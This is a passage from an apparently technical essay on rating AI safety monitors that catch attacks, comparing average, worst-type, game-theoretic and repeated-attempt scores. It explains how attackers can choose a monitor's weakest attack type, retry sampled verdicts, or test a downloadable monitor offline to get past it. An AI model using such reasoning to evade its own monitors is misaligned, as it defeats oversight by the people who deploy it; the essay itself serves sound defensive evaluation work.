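Suppose each monitor has a single ability $\theta$, and its chance of catching attack $j$ is $F_j(\theta)$, which rises with ability for every attack. The Rasch model has this property, and so does the two-parameter model if all discriminations are positive. Let monitor 1 be abler than monitor 2, so $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, and let attackers have the same attacks available against both. Call the attack that monitor 1 catches least often $j^*$. Then

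$$\min_j F_j(\theta_2) \;\le\; F_{j^*}(\theta_2) \;<\; F_{j^*}(\theta_1) \;=\; \min_j F_j(\theta_1).$$

The first step holds because monitor 2's lowest rate can't be above its rate on $j^*$, and the second holds because monitor 1 is more able. The more able monitor therefore also has the higher worst-case score, even if the two monitors have different worst attacks. Since a minimum is never above an average, letting attackers choose lowers each monitor's score unless that monitor catches every attack equally often.

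Here is the result for two monitors under the Rasch model:

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| Ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 63% | 27% |

The proof also holds for types of attack, because a monitor that does better on every attack does better on the average of any group of them. For the same reason, the monitor with higher ability also scores better on any mix of attacks. So if a single ability describes the monitors, a buyer who only wants to know which is best can use any of the four scores.

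The abler monitor can catch a smaller share of attacks if the same attacks are not available against both monitors. For example, if attackers can use attacks of difficulty 3 against the monitor of ability 2, but only attacks of difficulty 1 against the monitor of ability 1, the abler monitor catches 27% and the weaker one 50%. This could happen if a popular monitor attracts more skilled attackers, or if attackers can download one monitor but not the other.

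The monitors' order can also change if their detection curves cross, as they did for V and W, whose detection fell at different speeds as attacks got harder. Crossing is normal when monitors have several abilities. A is better than B on two types of attack and worse on the third, much as GPT-5.4 and PIGuard each led on a different jailbreak collection in BELLS-O. No single ability can produce A's and B's rates, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and which one ranks higher depends on the score used.

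### Problems with scoring the worst type

The worst-type rate depends on which attack types testers include. If they add attacks hidden in images, every monitor that reads only text will score about zero, so the rate will no longer distinguish between those monitors.

It also depends on how finely testers divide the list. Suppose B's first type consists of two techniques, and B catches every attack that uses the first technique, which accounts for two thirds of the type, but only 55% of those that use the second. B's rate for the whole type is still 85%, but listing the techniques separately lowers its worst score to 55%, below A's 60%. Splitting a type can lower the worst score but never raise it. If every attack counts as its own type, a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same attack scores zero unless it catches every attack.

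Chance errors lower the minimum further, because the type with the lowest measured rate often scored that low partly by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the closely related problem of measuring gaps in a model's accuracy between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups. All six of the common measures they tested, including the difference between the best and worst group, overstated the true gaps, and the error grew with the number of groups. They did not study the minimum by itself, but a similar argument applies, because the average of a minimum can't exceed the minimum of the averages.

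The error can be large. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate is 80% for every attack type, and a tester has 400 attacks. With ten types of 40 attacks each, the lowest measured rate will be about 70% on average. With 20 types of 20 attacks each, it will be about 62%.

Using the lowest measured rate penalises monitors that perform similarly across attack types more than monitors with one clear weakness. With 40 attacks per type, A's lowest measured rate averages 60%, which matches its true lowest rate, because types 1 and 2 almost never measure lower than type 3. B's three rates are so close that any of them can measure lowest, so its lowest measured rate averages about 77% instead of the true 80%. B still scores higher than A, but this bias could reverse the ranking of two monitors whose true lowest rates were closer.

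One remedy is to retest the type that looks weakest, using fresh attacks. The new result excludes any bad luck that made the type look weak in the first test, but it will overstate the minimum if another type is really weaker.

Another is to pool the estimates across types. Each type's measured rate moves towards the monitor's average, and moves further when the type had few attacks:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \gamma \cdot \text{measured rate} + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{average}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2}.$$

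Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across types, and SE is the standard error of the measured rate. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points and SE is 6.3, then $\gamma$ is about 0.38. If a monitor averages 80% and its measured rate on one type is 65%, its pooled rate for that type is 74%. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) reports that such estimates were consistently more precise than separate estimates for each subgroup.

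Pooling alone may not help much. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Their best method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points, but pulling the estimates towards a common average accounted for little of this reduction. Most of it came from other information, especially the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Attack difficulties calibrated on a panel could provide similar information for monitors, so difficulty adjustment should help even someone who only wants detection rates by attack type.

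But pooling can also hide a real weakness in a type with few attacks. The lowest pooled rate tends to slightly overestimate the true minimum, while the lowest raw rate tends to underestimate it. For A, with 40 attacks per type, the effect would be small. Its rates differ so much between types that pooling would raise the third rate only from 60% to about 63%.

Neither remedy deals with the assumption that all types are equally harmful and equally easy to produce. Suppose a missed attack of type 1 or 2 does four times as much harm as one of type 3. The expected harm per attack is then the miss rate times 4, 4 or 1:

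| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Monitor B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Now A is the better choice even against an attacker who picks the worst type. The ranking is the same if all three types do equal harm but each type 3 attempt uses four times as much of the attacker's fixed budget, since the attacker then gets a quarter as many tries. These weights are judgments that people will dispute, but the unweighted minimum also relies on a judgment. It assumes that all the weights are equal, which will rarely be the most plausible assumption.

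### Letting an opponent choose the tasks

Averages have a problem too, because they depend on how a test divides attacks into types. If a tester includes type 3 twice under different names, A's average falls to 77.5% and B's to 81.75%, so B takes the lead. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues give an example with three AI agents and three tasks in which adding a slight variant of one task swaps the first- and last-place agents. They wanted a score that would not change if someone added a copy of a task or an agent, so that testers could include every task and agent they had.

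Their solution, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a game. Applied to monitors, which is an inference from their work on game-playing programs, it has a defender who chooses a monitor and an attacker who chooses a type of attack. Both may choose at random with any probabilities they like. If $d_{ik}$ is monitor $i$'s detection rate on type $k$, the defender wants a high detection rate and the attacker a low one, and the value of the game is

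$$v = \max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_i\sum_k p_i\, q_k\, d_{ik},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the defender uses monitor $i$ and $q_k$ the probability that the attacker uses type $k$. At the equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities. Each monitor's score is its average detection rate under the attacker's equilibrium mix. If several equilibria exist, Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

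With only A and B, the defender always uses B and the attacker always uses type 3. The value is 80%, and the scores equal the worst-type rates. Things get more interesting with a third monitor, C, which is weak on type 1:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Worst | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 95% | 60% | 83.3% | 60% | 73.1% |
| Monitor B | 85% | 82% | 80% | 82.3% | 80% | 81.9% |
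| Monitor C | 60% | 95% | 95% | 83.3% | 60% | 81.9% |

The defender now uses B with probability 0.875 and C with probability 0.125, and the attacker uses type 1 with probability 0.375 and type 3 with probability 0.625. Adding a copy of type 3 changes none of the scores, because every monitor still faces the same attacks however the attacker divides the 0.625 between the two copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if a single scale of skill and difficulty explains the results, the equilibrium is the most skilled agent paired with the hardest task. This agrees with the result above that attackers cannot change the ranking when only one ability is involved. When they applied the method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, human players tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had seemed better because the collection had too many games that suited them.

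The table also shows two weaknesses of game scores. First, simply adding C to the comparison raised A's score from 60% to 73.1%. Second, C shares first place even though an attacker who knew a developer used only C would choose type 1 and get past it 40% of the time. C's score measures how well it does against an attacker who is mainly worried about B. A developer who will deploy one monitor should therefore look at its worst-type rate, weighted for harm and cost, rather than its game score.

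Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, that a small change in the results can change the equilibrium abruptly, and that the method's adversarial view can be too harsh. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) adds that the method can ignore most of the tasks, as the game above ignores type 2, and that it gives evaluators no way to weight some tasks more than others. The paper also objects that the method needs scores that are comparable between tasks. This matters less for monitors, because detection rates are on a common scale if the false-alarm rate is fixed.

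One proposal treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Evaluators can then give important tasks more votes, and the tasks' scores need not be comparable. But the vote doesn't reflect the size of each lead. A wins the vote because it beats B on two of the three types, by 10 and 13 points, even though it loses on the third by 20.

Later work extended the game approach to public leaderboards, where users submit prompts and vote on which of two language models answered better. These leaderboards often use Elo, a chess rating system that predicts each result from the difference between two ratings, much as the Rasch model does with ability and difficulty. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses a prompt, earning more when the two models' answers differ more in quality.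 The paper compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, a version of Gemini, did badly. The model's Elo rank had dropped well down the list with 250 copies, but it still ranked first in the game with 500. The guarantee that copies won't affect the game's rankings covers only exact copies, though the ranks changed gradually when the added prompts were near-copies. The same Gemini model judged the answers, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two rating methods.

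In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that a related method is unaffected by copies in games with any number of players, and that an agent that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models tied for first because each was especially good at something different. Marris and colleagues consider such ties reasonable when no model is best at everything. *Game Arena* (2026) rates models at the party game Werewolf using an equilibrium spread over as many models and roles as possible, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium might rest on a single role and therefore on a few noisy results.

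In the games of Liu and Marris and their colleagues, the player who picks the tasks wants to separate the models. Marris and colleagues chose this objective because they found it unsatisfying to judge models only on the hardest tasks. It suits a leaderboard but is wrong for an attacker. If every monitor catches only 10% of some type of attack, that type doesn't separate them and gets no weight, but a real attacker would use nothing else. The older game, in which the opponent wants the defender to fail, is closer to the problem monitors face.

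### Repeated attempts

All of these scores are for a single attempt, but an attacker may need only one miss and can often try again. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability $d$, independently, the chance of at least one miss in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - d^K.$$

If a monitor detects 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. That chance is 9.5% at a detection rate of 99.9%, and 99.4% at a rate of 95%. Monitors with almost the same detection rate on single attempts can therefore differ greatly against a persistent attacker. Their ranking stays the same if attackers get the same number of independent attempts against each.

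The 63% chance applies only if detections have no consequences. If the developer blocks the attacker at the first detection, the attacker succeeds only if the first try evades the monitor, which has a 1% chance. Blocking after the third detection raises the chance of success to 3%. Blocking works only if the attacker can't return under another name, since one try from each of 100 accounts again gives a 63% chance of success.

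It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that large automated cyberattacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because every attempt uses the same technique. In the extreme case, an attacker repeats one attack against a classifier that always gives the same input the same verdict, so every attempt has the same result.

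A language model that samples its verdicts lies somewhere in between. It may catch one attack every time and miss a different attack 20% of the time. The table shows the chance of at least one miss when the average miss rate on a single try is 1% in every row. In the middle row, the miss rates of different attacks follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so most are close to zero and a few are much higher.

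| | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent attack each time | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One attack repeated, miss rates vary between attacks | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One attack repeated, fixed verdicts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the beta distribution in this way for attacks on language models. It distinguishes between a series of unrelated harmful requests, where only the average success rate matters, and repeated attempts at one request, where the spread matters too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slow rise in the middle row. For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, because some tasks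 have almost no chance of success on each try.

Repeating a request still helps attackers against some language models, as the resampling experiment of Chouldechova and colleagues showed. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with an ordinary randomness setting. In their main test, a version of Llama 2 complied with none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests, but when they drew 100 responses to each, their language-model judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 100 chances per request to wrongly flag a response. The figure shouldn't be applied to monitors, but the result is a reason to test a monitor more than once on each attack if its verdicts are sampled.

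Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the first row of the table, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. Lohn models such attackers for computer networks with several layers of defence, where a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. With 15 layers that each take about 20 tries to break, and a 5% chance per try that the defender notices and removes the attacker, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. A small chance of detection on each try can therefore be enough if attackers need many tries. A lone monitor that attackers can test on their own computers lacks this protection, because the developer never sees the failed tries.

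Blocking people at the first flag also blocks harmless users, because false alarms add up over many requests, as misses do. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. If the developer waits for three flags, the chance of blocking that person falls to 8%, but an attacker's chance of getting past the 99% monitor rises from 1% to 3%.
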